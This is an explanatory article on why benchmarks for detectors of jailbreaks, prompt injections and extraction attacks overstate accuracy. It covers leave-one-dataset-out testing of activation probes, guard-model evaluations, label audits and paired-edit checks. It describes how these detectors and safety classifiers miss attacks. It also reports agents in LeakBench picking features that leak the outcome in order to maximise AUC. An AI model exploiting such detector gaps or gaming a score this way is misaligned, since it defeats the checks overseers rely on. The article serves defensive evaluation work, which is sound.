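Some malicious prompts are plain requests for harmful help. Others are jailbreaks, which are worded to get a model past its safety training, or prompt injections, which are meant to replace the instructions a model is following. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the new instructions in material the model reads while working, such as an email. Extraction attacks are meant to make a model reveal something hidden, such as a password.

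Many collections of attacks contain no harmless prompts for comparison, so researchers combine them with datasets of ordinary text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined a benchmark built in this way from 18 public datasets. The author works for Zenity, a security company, and published the study at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The benchmark holds about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged one very small dataset with a larger one of the same kind, which left 17 for testing:

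| Type of dataset | Datasets | Prompts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly malicious | 6 | 23,120 | Harmful requests, password extraction, emails with injections |
| Wholly benign | 5 | 40,922 | Business emails, questions and tasks for a chatbot |
| Mixed | 6 | 40,992 | Collections of injections and jailbreaks with some harmless prompts |

For 61% of the prompts, the dataset alone determines the label, and two of the mixed datasets are more than 90% malicious. A predictor given only the dataset each prompt came from would have 90% accuracy and an AUC of 0.97, by the source-only formula given earlier.

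Some datasets are easy to recognise. In Mosscap, a collection of 10,000 attempts to extract a password, every prompt comes after the same instruction to keep that password secret. A classifier could label every Mosscap prompt correctly by detecting this instruction, regardless of what the user wrote.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin trained probes on four language models. The main probe was a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B, taken at the end of the user's message. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation divided the prompts at random, so the training set always included other prompts from the same dataset as each test prompt.

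Leave-one-dataset-out testing asks how the classifier does on a collection it has never met:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the 17 datasets.
5. Compute accuracy for each dataset, and a single AUC from all the scores together.

The last step pools the scores because AUC cannot be computed for a dataset that contains only malicious or only benign prompts. Researchers in other areas of machine learning had already used this method before Fomin applied it to malicious prompts.

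| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets held out | Stated gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The printed AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5, and rounding can't explain a discrepancy that large. Fomin also reports choosing each model's layer by its accuracy on held-out datasets, so some of the held-out figures may be slightly too high.

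Pooling the 17 probes' scores could exaggerate the gap, because the scores may be on different scales. The best cut-off for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. So even when a probe ranks the prompts in its own dataset well, its scores can be misleading when compared with other probes' scores. The AUC within each mixed dataset, which comes from a single probe, ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

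Removing a dataset that contains only malicious prompts also leaves fewer malicious examples to train on, which could lower all the scores. Fomin guarded against this by giving the two classes equal total weight in training.

Six of the datasets have an official test set. For these, one can compare a probe that trained on other prompts from the same dataset with one that had never seen the dataset:

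| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of prompts, which could explain small gaps such as Deepset's but not the four large ones.

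Results on the other datasets were just as uneven. With Llama, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides injections in the output of software tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With the smallest Qwen model, it caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. When the probe read Llama's activations a few tokens later, it caught 65% of the HarmBench requests, but its detection rate on LLMail, a set of emails with injections, fell from 71% to 29%. A developer can therefore learn little from an average over datasets about how well the probe will work on a new one.

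### Do the probes rely on recognising the dataset?

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. Its inputs came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers hope that each corresponds to a recognisable concept. The classifier identified the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. With raw activations as inputs, its accuracy was 89.1%. As with the network that could identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, this shows that the information is available, but not that the detector uses it.

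Fomin therefore also measured how much a detector's features depend on particular datasets. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Let wⱼ be the coefficient of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when dataset i is missing. The feature's coefficient retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 when the classifier is trained on three datasets. It is 1.9 without the first dataset, 2.1 without the second and 0.06 without the third. The ratios to the original coefficient are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, so the retention, which is the smallest ratio, is 0.03. Nearly all of the feature's weight came from the third dataset. If the coefficient changed sign when a dataset was left out, the ratio would be negative.

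Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look like good signs of an attack.

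Low retention does not always mean that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attempts to steal passwords, a feature that detects them will lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out, even though it is a legitimate sign of malice. Deleting Llama's 14 shortcut features also lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

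Fomin then tried seven remedies, the last of them on Gemma and the rest on Llama:

| Remedy | Change with datasets held out, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the probe's features so that they do not reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
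| Weight the kinds of attack equally | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be measured in accuracy and the 8.4-point gap in AUC, but the changes are all too small for the difference in metric to matter. The tuning was not exhaustive, and the first remedy gave unstable results.

Removing 16 directions that identify datasets was the most informative of the seven methods. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions changed average accuracy by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify datasets thus seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, as expected when most datasets have only one label. A dataset of password thefts differs from a dataset of business emails in both format and intent, and a method that uses only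 the dataset's name cannot separate these two differences.

### Harmless prompts in the form of malicious ones

Rewriting the prompts can separate form from content more directly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) first trained probes in the usual way, each to distinguish one malicious dataset from one benign dataset. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same pair was consistently above 98%.

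They then trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and malicious questions from one of two other datasets, and tested them on three unseen datasets. Across seven language models, the probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, but 0.0% to 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

Guessing would have caught half of these prompts, so results near zero suggest that the probes had learned a feature that misled them on the new data. That feature could plausibly be sentence form. If the malicious training prompts are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, a probe can learn to treat commands as harmless. It would then tend to miss the prompts in AdvBench, which are largely commands.

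As a baseline that used only wording, Wang and colleagues tested naive Bayes, a simple method, on counts of words and short word sequences. It scored 84% to 100% on held-out prompts from the same pairs of datasets, and mostly over 95%. Wording is therefore nearly enough to get the labels right, so a high score on these pairs can't show whether a probe does anything more. The probes may still work differently from word counts. Wording is also sometimes relevant, since the name of a weapon is evidence about what a request is for.

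In the main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The correct label for every rewritten prompt is "benign", so an accuracy of 24% means that the probe misclassified 76% of them as malicious. According to one caption, the probes "maintain high accuracy" on the rewritten prompts, but the table shows the opposite.

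In a further step, GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten prompts so that they no longer had the form of the originals. The correct answer was still "benign". The results for probes that had trained on Alpaca and AdvBench were:

| Model | Original test | Harmless rewrites | Harmless rewrites, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
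| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Across four malicious datasets and two benign ones, accuracy on the harmless rewrites ranged from 8% to 37%. Some rewrites may have kept a harmful meaning and been correctly flagged, but this is very unlikely for most of them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

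The recovery in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Paraphrasing also makes a prompt unlike anything in the malicious training set, and the tests on HarmBench and AdvBench showed that probes tend to classify unfamiliar prompts as benign even when they are malicious. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would show whether the probes still classified them as malicious.

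The language models themselves did much better than the probe when the researchers asked them to classify prompts. Three models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. The models therefore contain the information needed to recognise these harmful requests, but the probe failed to use it.

Asking a model to judge prompts does not work equally well for every kind of attack, though. When Fomin tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, the model caught 86% of the harmful requests but only 7% of the indirect injections. On a smaller sample, the detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93% depending on how the question was worded, and the wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

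### Other explanations for the gap

A classifier may miss attacks in a held-out dataset because they are unlike any in its training data, which would not be evidence that it learned a shortcut. Fomin's results partly support this explanation. Accuracy on the two datasets of plain harmful requests was 71.1% when they were held out one at a time and 44.6% when both were held out together, so training on similar requests clearly helped.

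For the other attacks, removing all the jailbreak datasets together, or all the indirect-injection datasets, lowered accuracy by only about one point more than removing them one at a time. When datasets were held out one at a time, accuracy also varied widely within each kind of attack. It was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, which both contain harmful requests, and 98.9% on InjecAgent and 63.1% on BIPIA, which both contain indirect injections. The format and style of each collection evidently affect accuracy a great deal.

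What counts as malicious also varies between datasets. ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector caught all the extraction attacks in Fomin's benchmark, 74% of the jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. Asking a chatbot for dangerous information without any trick is not prompt injection, so letting these requests through may have been correct under the detector's definition.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap for the same company's detector, which had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts. The paper describes this as a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the detector's release. But JBB-Behaviors contains plain requests, half harmful and half benign, and the detector also missed every plain harmful request in Fomin's benchmark. The zero is explained at least as well by the detector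 and the dataset using different definitions of a malicious prompt.

A probe trained on part of Qualifire scored 95.8% on the rest, so the dataset's labels are predictable. This could be because the labels follow Qualifire's own definition consistently or because its malicious prompts have a recognisable style. Fomin's within-dataset scores cannot show which explanation is right.

### Does the gap remain in mixed datasets?

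The accuracy gap persists in datasets that contain both labels, so recognising the dataset does not seem to be the whole problem. On the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average with the dataset held out than under cross-validation, with gaps ranging from 3.4 to 22.2 points. Fomin left BIPIA out of this figure because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Including it raises the gap to 41.1 points.

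This rules out the explanation that the gap exists only because most datasets have a single label. Sources could still be a cause, because a mixed dataset can combine attacks from one source with harmless prompts from another, and a classifier could learn to tell the two sources apart. Different definitions of "malicious" could also produce a gap in mixed datasets.

On WildJailbreak, one of the five datasets, the probe scored 78.6% with the dataset held out, less than the 90.5% it would have scored by always answering "malicious". On each of the other four, it scored 15 to 27 points higher than it would have by always giving the more common label.

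### What an AUC of 0.91 is worth

An AUC of 0.912 on unseen datasets is far above chance, so the probes must have learned something that transfers. Varied training data probably helps. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on a single pair of datasets caught at most 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. Fomin's probe, trained on all the other datasets in the benchmark, caught 90.8% and 42.8%. The two studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough.

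Some of this transfer may still come from shared sources. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them benign. When one dataset is held out, the copies in the others stay in the training data, so leave-one-dataset-out testing does not eliminate this leakage, contrary to what Fomin states. The benign datasets also resemble each other in style, which makes each one easier to recognise as harmless when it is held out.

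A classifier with a high AUC can also perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a product needs. When the cut-off was set so that the Llama probe flagged 3% of prompts in the benign datasets, the probe caught 60% of the indirect injections. If one email in 1,000 contained an injection, a million emails would produce about 600 correct alerts and 30,000 false ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20% of the injections and 20% of the jailbreaks. PromptGuard 2, a detector from Meta, caught 37% of the injections and 49% of the jailbreaks at the same rate, but its developers may have trained it on some of these datasets, so the comparison may favour it.

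### Guard models in use

Tests of released detectors mostly support the finding that accuracy depends on the dataset. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several classifiers on three datasets and tested them on three unseen combinations. The two strongest, both fine-tuned language models, had AUCs of about 0.98 on held-out prompts from the training datasets and 0.82 to 0.88 on the unseen combinations.

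They also tested LLM Guard's scanner, which uses ProtectAI's detector. LLM Guard is a toolkit for protecting products built on language models. On a large set of ordinary injections, the scanner had a higher AUC than the comparison classifiers. In another set, the harmless prompts deliberately contained words typical of attacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the scanner caught 33% of attacks in the first set and 0.3% in the second.

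A simple word-frequency model did best in that second test. Its AUC was 0.92, higher than its 0.90 on prompts from its own training datasets. Akinrele and Gowda conclude that wording in the test set reveals the labels. The test set takes its attacks from one dataset and its harmless prompts from another, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut can still score well on it, as one can on data from a new hospital.

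*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the largest drop. Young tested ten released guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard, the most accurate model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. LlamaGuard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

These figures depend on both how well each classifier detects malicious prompts and the share of prompts that were harmless, which was about 38% in the public set but only 7% in the new one. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the percentage of malicious prompts each classifier caught. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so its detection did get worse. LlamaGuard caught about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so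 its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set.

Even the drop for Qwen3Guard has more than one possible cause. Young wrote the new prompts for the study and disguised most of them as research or business requests, which makes them harder to detect than blunt requests for harm. The model may also have been trained on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove this.

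*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector called AdvGuard on four families of attacks meant to extract a model's hidden instructions, leaving each family out of training in turn. In an apparent exception to the pattern, the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms. But the harmless prompts in training and testing all came from one pool. A detector could reach this score by learning to recognize that pool and flagging everything else, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms on harmless prompts from elsewhere.

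*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a different approach to harmless examples. One of its benchmarks contained only attack emails, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each of the 272 emails without the injection. The harmless half therefore has the same topics and senders as the malicious half. But if the language model also changed the emails' style, a classifier could learn to recognise the rewriting.

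The most encouraging evidence is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). The paper describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the monitoring of Google's public Gemini models. All the test sets differed from the training data in some way, for instance by containing much longer prompts, whole conversations or known jailbreaks.

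Earlier probes did badly on long inputs, partly because averaging over every token dilutes a short harmful passage. A new design that uses the highest-scoring token instead did better. Probes also needed varied training data to generalise broadly. With the new design and varied data, the best probes made about as few errors as a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs much more to run. Kramár and colleagues report that jailbreaks and long conversations remain partly unsolved, and that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

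## What must a benchmark show before its accuracy counts as evidence?

A fall in accuracy on unseen datasets shows that a score does not carry over, but often not why. The four checks below help narrow down the cause. They work best in order, because the earlier results help to interpret the later ones.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the labelling rule and the source of every example | Hidden circularity and hidden shared-source splits | Whether the labels are right |
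| Have people label a sample without seeing the rule, the label or the source | A large share of wrong labels | Whether a classifier needs the construct to match the labels |
| Score simple predictors that see only surface features | An easy route to the labels through those features | Whether the classifier takes such a route, and whether subtler ones exist |
| Edit examples in pairs | Answers that ignore the construct or follow the edited surface features | Behaviour on edits nobody tried |

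Few benchmarks come with this much evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmark papers from leading conferences. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers they both read (a kappa-like coefficient of 0.52). The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

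Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including defining the phenomenon, documenting reused data, testing whether models saw the questions in training, and studying the cases that models get wrong. Studying those cases helps less when a fixed rule computed the labels and the score is near 100%, because the model then matches most of the wrong labels and the benchmark counts those answers as right.

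### The labelling rule and the source of every example

A useful record states how each label was assigned, including any cut-off, and where each example came from. Other people can then run the circularity test on the right features, keep all examples from the same source on one side of the train-test split, and see whether the source alone determines the label.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found two such cases among six benchmarks for models that read images and text. These benchmarks test whether a model recognises that a request is unsafe in the situation shown. In MSSBench's chat tasks, the safe photographs come from COCO, a large public collection, while the benchmark's designers found the unsafe ones on the web. In MOSSBench, all 300 items in one part are safe and all 244 in another are unsafe.

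Recording sources also lets software do part of the work. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) is a software package that builds splits by patient, laboratory batch or study, and saves the split with the results. Its worked example shows that a clean split does not prevent leakage through a feature computed from the labels. The data are 40 simulated people with three measurements each, and the features are random noise. With each person kept on one side of the split, the AUC was 0.54. Korkmaz then added each person's share of positive outcomes as a feature, and the AUC rose to 0.92 with the same split.

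For forecasts, the record should also state when each feature becomes available. This matters more now that AI agents have begun to build clinical models. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents synthetic hospital records and asked them to predict which patients would die in hospital. The features included three that nobody knows at admission: the length of the stay, the procedures performed and any later complications.

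In September 2026, agents using GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each chose such features in 10 of 10 runs when the researchers told them only to maximise AUC. When the instructions added that the prediction takes place at admission, neither agent chose them in any of 10 runs. The first instructions did not say when the prediction takes place, so the agents broke no instruction by choosing these features. Choosing them improved the score, and a simple program that repeatedly adds whichever feature improves the score most also picked all three. Even with the added instruction, two older models still chose such features in 9 and 4 of 10 runs, although no full logs of those runs survive.

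The problem has little effect on the AUC. On 430,731 real admissions, features from after the prediction time raised the AUC by only 0.07, but they raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, by 0.38. The second measure is more sensitive here because only 2% of the patients died.

Column names cannot replace a record of where each feature came from. When Bao and colleagues gave the late features names that sounded like admission data, such as "severity index" for the length of stay, a filter for suspicious names caught none of the 10 leaks, where before it had caught all 10. A check that traced each feature to its declared source still caught all 10. However, that check relies on the declarations being correct, and independent experts have not yet validated LeakBench's rules.

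### Labels from people who cannot see the rule

Publishing the rule doesn't show how often it is right. For that, people have to judge a random sample of the test cases without knowing the rule, the computed label, the source or the classifier's answer. Suppose they judge 200 cases and agree with the label on 170. The estimated label validity is 85%, with a 95% interval of

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 80% to 90%.

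The interval for label validity also gives bounds on construct accuracy. At a benchmark accuracy of 0.99, the two can differ by at most 0.01, so the sample puts construct accuracy between 0.79 and 0.91. With 800 cases and the same rate of agreement, the range would narrow to about 0.82 to 0.88.

The evaluator should also compare the classifier's answers directly with the reviewers' judgements. This adds little when the score is 0.99, but when the score is 0.80 and label validity is 85%, the bounds alone leave construct accuracy anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95. If one label is rare, a random sample will contain too few examples of it, so the evaluator can instead draw, say, 100 cases with each label and weight the results by how common the labels are.

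Rechecking only the cases a classifier got wrong saves effort, but it reveals little about the classifier's true accuracy, because every label the review overturns raises the score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers re-examined 1,420 of its failures on English-language safety tests. They judged 77% of the labels wrong among prompts labelled harmful that the model had passed as safe, but only 3% among prompts labelled safe that it had flagged. This difference suggests that the tests label too many prompts as harmful.

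Rechecking only the cases a classifier got wrong can be misleading. Suppose a classifier scores 99% on 10,000 cases, and reviewers overturn the labels of 60 of its 100 failures. Its corrected score is 99.6%. But if 15% of all the labels are wrong, another 1,440 wrong labels are among the 9,900 cases that nobody rechecked, and the classifier is right about the construct only 85.2% of the time.

Reviewers also need to understand the question in the same way. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether scientific sentences claim more than their evidence supports. Three people read 478 pairs of sentences in random order, each pair an original and an edited version, without knowing which was which or what kind of edit had been made. For each pair, they had to say which sentence, if either, claimed too much and quote the words responsible, so that others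 could examine any disagreement.

On average, any two of the three readers agreed on 85% of the pairs. The researchers had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%. One type that fell below this threshold was adding a phrase that describes something already named in the sentence. One reader thought this usually changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. A larger sample would not have resolved the disagreement, because the instructions did not say what should count as changing the claim.

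People compute labels because independent ones cost too much, but an audit needs far fewer labels than training does, and the number does not grow with the size of the benchmark. If three people each spend two minutes on each of 200 messages, the work takes 20 hours in total. Even 50 cases can be enough to refute a strong claim. If the reviewers agree with 85% of those labels, the interval runs from about 75% to 95%, so a classifier with a benchmark accuracy of 99% probably has a construct accuracy of no more than 96%.

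The objection is stronger where a judgement requires a specialist, a second scan or months of follow-up. Chen and colleagues designed blinded labels to replace an existing set and to find out how much the old labels exaggerate accuracy, but they have not measured this because it would take another large round of human labelling. A developer who lacks the resources for an audit can still report how well the classifier agrees with the rule, but should describe the result as agreement with the rule.

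### How much of the score needs only surface features?

A benchmark's labels can be correct and still be easy to predict without judging what the benchmark is meant to measure. In the chat part of MSSBench, unsafe photographs tend to be larger than safe ones. Barrios and Barrios tested a rule that uses only image size, answering "unsafe" if the longer side exceeds 640 pixels. It was right for 82.3% of the 1,200 cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, at 88.4%. Two others did not differ significantly from the rule, and four did worse.

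A strong surface-only baseline shows that the benchmark cannot distinguish a model that judges safety from one that reads the file size. It does not prove that any of the models used image size. When the researchers padded all the images to the same dimensions, the AUCs of the two open models that had ranked the scenes best fell by only 0.013 and 0.006. To distinguish the two kinds of model, the researchers selected 88 pairs of images that matched in size. On these pairs, the rule scored 50% and the commercial models scored 66.5% to 92.0%.

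In a general account of such benchmarks, Chen and colleagues call a label *provenance-inherited* if it follows from how the item was produced, and not from a reading by a person who doesn't know how it was produced. The prepared false answers in hallucination datasets, described earlier, have such labels. These labels can be correct and still be predictable from length or style.

To measure how much room a benchmark leaves for real judgement, they define its *validation power*:

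validation power = human ceiling − best surface-only score.

The human ceiling and the surface-only predictor's score both measure agreement with the labels, corrected for chance as in the kappa coefficient. The human ceiling is the agreement people reach when they judge the items themselves. If people reach a kappa of 0.80 and the best surface-only predictor reaches 0.78, a classifier's score of 0.80 is almost no evidence that it uses more than surface features. If the surface-only predictor reaches 0.20, the same score is good evidence.

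The surface-only score depends on which predictors the evaluator tries, so Chen and colleagues fixed three in advance:

- One sees only the length of the text.
- One sees ten simple measures, such as the number of punctuation marks and the rates of digits, capital letters and hedging words.
- One sees short sequences of characters.

If a classifier can succeed using length alone, the problem is easy to identify and perhaps to fix. Success with character sequences is harder to interpret, because they can contain parts of meaningful words. The researchers keep items from the same source document on the same side of the split, and repeat each test with shuffled labels to check that the procedure itself does not leak information.

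They applied these predictors to public preference datasets, which pair two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers use such datasets to test language-model judges and reward models, which score answers during training. Guessing would pick the better answer in 50% of pairs.

| Dataset | Origin of the label | Surface-only accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 54.7% |
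| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| A dataset of overstated scientific claims | Role in the pair | 99.6% |

The last dataset comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Its labels follow entirely from how they made the items, and surface features predict nearly all of those labels. The four public datasets are much better, but a score of 65% on one of them may show only that the judge prefers a certain length or format.

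According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's designers tried to remove the usual advantage of long answers by requiring that the better answer be no longer than the worse one. The requirement evidently did not hold throughout, because the better answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs in the released data. Even so, it reversed the bias instead of removing it, since choosing the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench did better by including versions of both answers in three styles, so that style varies within the benchmark but does little to predict which answer is right.

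MT-Bench is harder to explain. Its labels come from people who compared the answers, so they are not provenance-inherited, yet they are the easiest of the public labels to recover. People may prefer longer or tidier answers, or the definition may not cover every way surface features can reveal a label. Chen and colleagues do not settle the question.

They also argue that a benchmark can look sound when predictors see one answer at a time and unsound when predictors see pairs. Their figures give this only limited support. The surface-only kappa fell from 0.30 with single answers to 0.25 with pairs on RewardBench, and rose from 0.30 to 0.35 on MT-Bench. The contrast looks larger in their text because they quote kappas for single answers and percentages for pairs. A kappa of 0.25 is the same as 62% when guessing gives 50%. Testing the baseline on the format the classifier receives is still sensible.

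The larger gap is that these results don't include human ceilings. For the public datasets, we therefore know the surface-only half of validation power, but not the difference between the two halves.

Before releasing a dataset, its builders can test how well surface features alone predict the labels. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of answers written at five levels from cold to warm. It reports that seven surface counts identify the right level 43.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and that the answer at one end of the scale is longer than its counterpart at the other end in 79.5% of cases. The paper also cites work by Namjoo and colleagues on TruthfulQA, where six measures of negation, hedging and length separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.715. After they removed the pairs in which these features most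 clearly revealed the right answer, the AUC fell to 0.528, and the ranking of models stayed the same.

### When a surface feature belongs to the construct

Removing every feature that predicts the label would be a mistake, because some surface features are real evidence. The word "may" is easy to count, but deleting it from "the drug may reduce pain" makes the claim stronger. Chen and colleagues first listed extra hedging among their harmless edits, then removed it after realising it changes how much a sentence claims. Whether a feature is real evidence also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, rewriting a sentence in a formal style changes its tone but not whether its claim is justified.

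HoliSafe, another benchmark that Barrios and Barrios examined, pairs safe and unsafe requests about the same image. The best model reached an AUC of 0.914 using only the text of the request. A request that names something dangerous is fair evidence of danger, so this score can support a claim about recognising unsafe requests, but not one about understanding images.

Evaluators can decide before they run the baseline which features count as part of the construct. A strong baseline then weakens only claims that go beyond the features it used. If the evaluators can't agree on whether a feature counts, they can vary it while keeping the correct answer fixed and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

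### Why edits have to go both ways

Suppose a classifier flags the message "Write an email that gets my colleague to tell me her password". If an evaluator replaces "her password" with "her lunch order", the message has the same form but asks for something different. The right answer changes, so the classifier's answer should too. If the evaluator instead rewords the original request as "I need my colleague's password, so draft an email that will get her to reveal it", the classifier's answer should stay the same.

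Either kind of edit alone is easy to pass. A classifier that flags everything never changes its answer, so it has a perfect record on edits of form. One that changed its answer after any edit at all would have a perfect record on edits of content. Averaging the two results gives 50% for both, which hides how differently they fail. Chen and colleagues therefore report two numbers:

- S, the share of surface edits after which the answer stays the same
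- R, the share of construct edits after which the answer changes

S and R were measured for seven language models acting as judges of scientific claims. A typical construct edit turned a claim about one river basin into a claim about all basins. With each judge's threshold set to keep S at 0.90 or more, the averages were S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, so the judges were steady but missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. They detected a stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some", 44.5% of the time, and the removal of a hedge only 21.0% of the time.

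These averages come mostly from small, inexpensive judges, and the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561. A looser threshold would also have raised R at the expense of S. S does not cover length, the surface feature that researchers worry about most, because the two types of edit that lengthened sentences were the ones the human readers disagreed on.

The same readers' responses show why people should check the edits, which a language model wrote. A majority confirmed the intended effect for only 246 of the 288 construct edits. The researchers dropped the 92 of the 190 surface edits that belonged to the two disputed types, and a majority confirmed 96 of the other 98. Early surface edits had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Without the check, a judge would have looked unstable for correctly reacting to that claim.

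Paired examples also allow stricter scoring. If two examples have the same surface and opposite labels, a predictor that sees only the surface gives both the same answer, so it gets 50% of the answers right but no complete pair. Barrios and Barrios used pairs to separate two further failures, lacking relevant information and applying a poor cut-off. One small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, rated the unsafe scene as riskier in 88.0% of 600 MSSBench pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. Its ratings evidently contained relevant information, but it applied a poor cut-off.

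When the researchers asked the model the same kinds of questions without mentioning safety, its answers contained a warning for 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones. A user who asks for advice on photographing trains while standing on the track sees only the answer. So even a valid score for labelling scenes would be weak evidence that the model warns people.

Edits can also test whether a suspected shortcut affects a particular classifier. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) distinguishes three findings that are easy to confuse: a cue predicts the label, the cue correlates with the classifier's decisions, or changing the cue alone changes those decisions. In their study of guard models for AI agents, one model blocked harmless actions more often when a certain cue was present. Rewriting the cue did not change that model's average blocking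 rate, although it did change another model's.

Many language models give different answers to the same request, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger repeated every request, alternated original and edited versions, and included a placebo edit that changed only the data's layout. They did not have independent people confirm that the real edits preserved the meaning, so some of the changes in blocking may have been reasonable. The treatment-invariance test applies the same idea to the grading rule instead of the classifier.

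### A worked report on a classifier with 99% accuracy

Suppose a company announces that its classifier recognises requests for help with fraud with 99% accuracy. All the figures in its full report are invented:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
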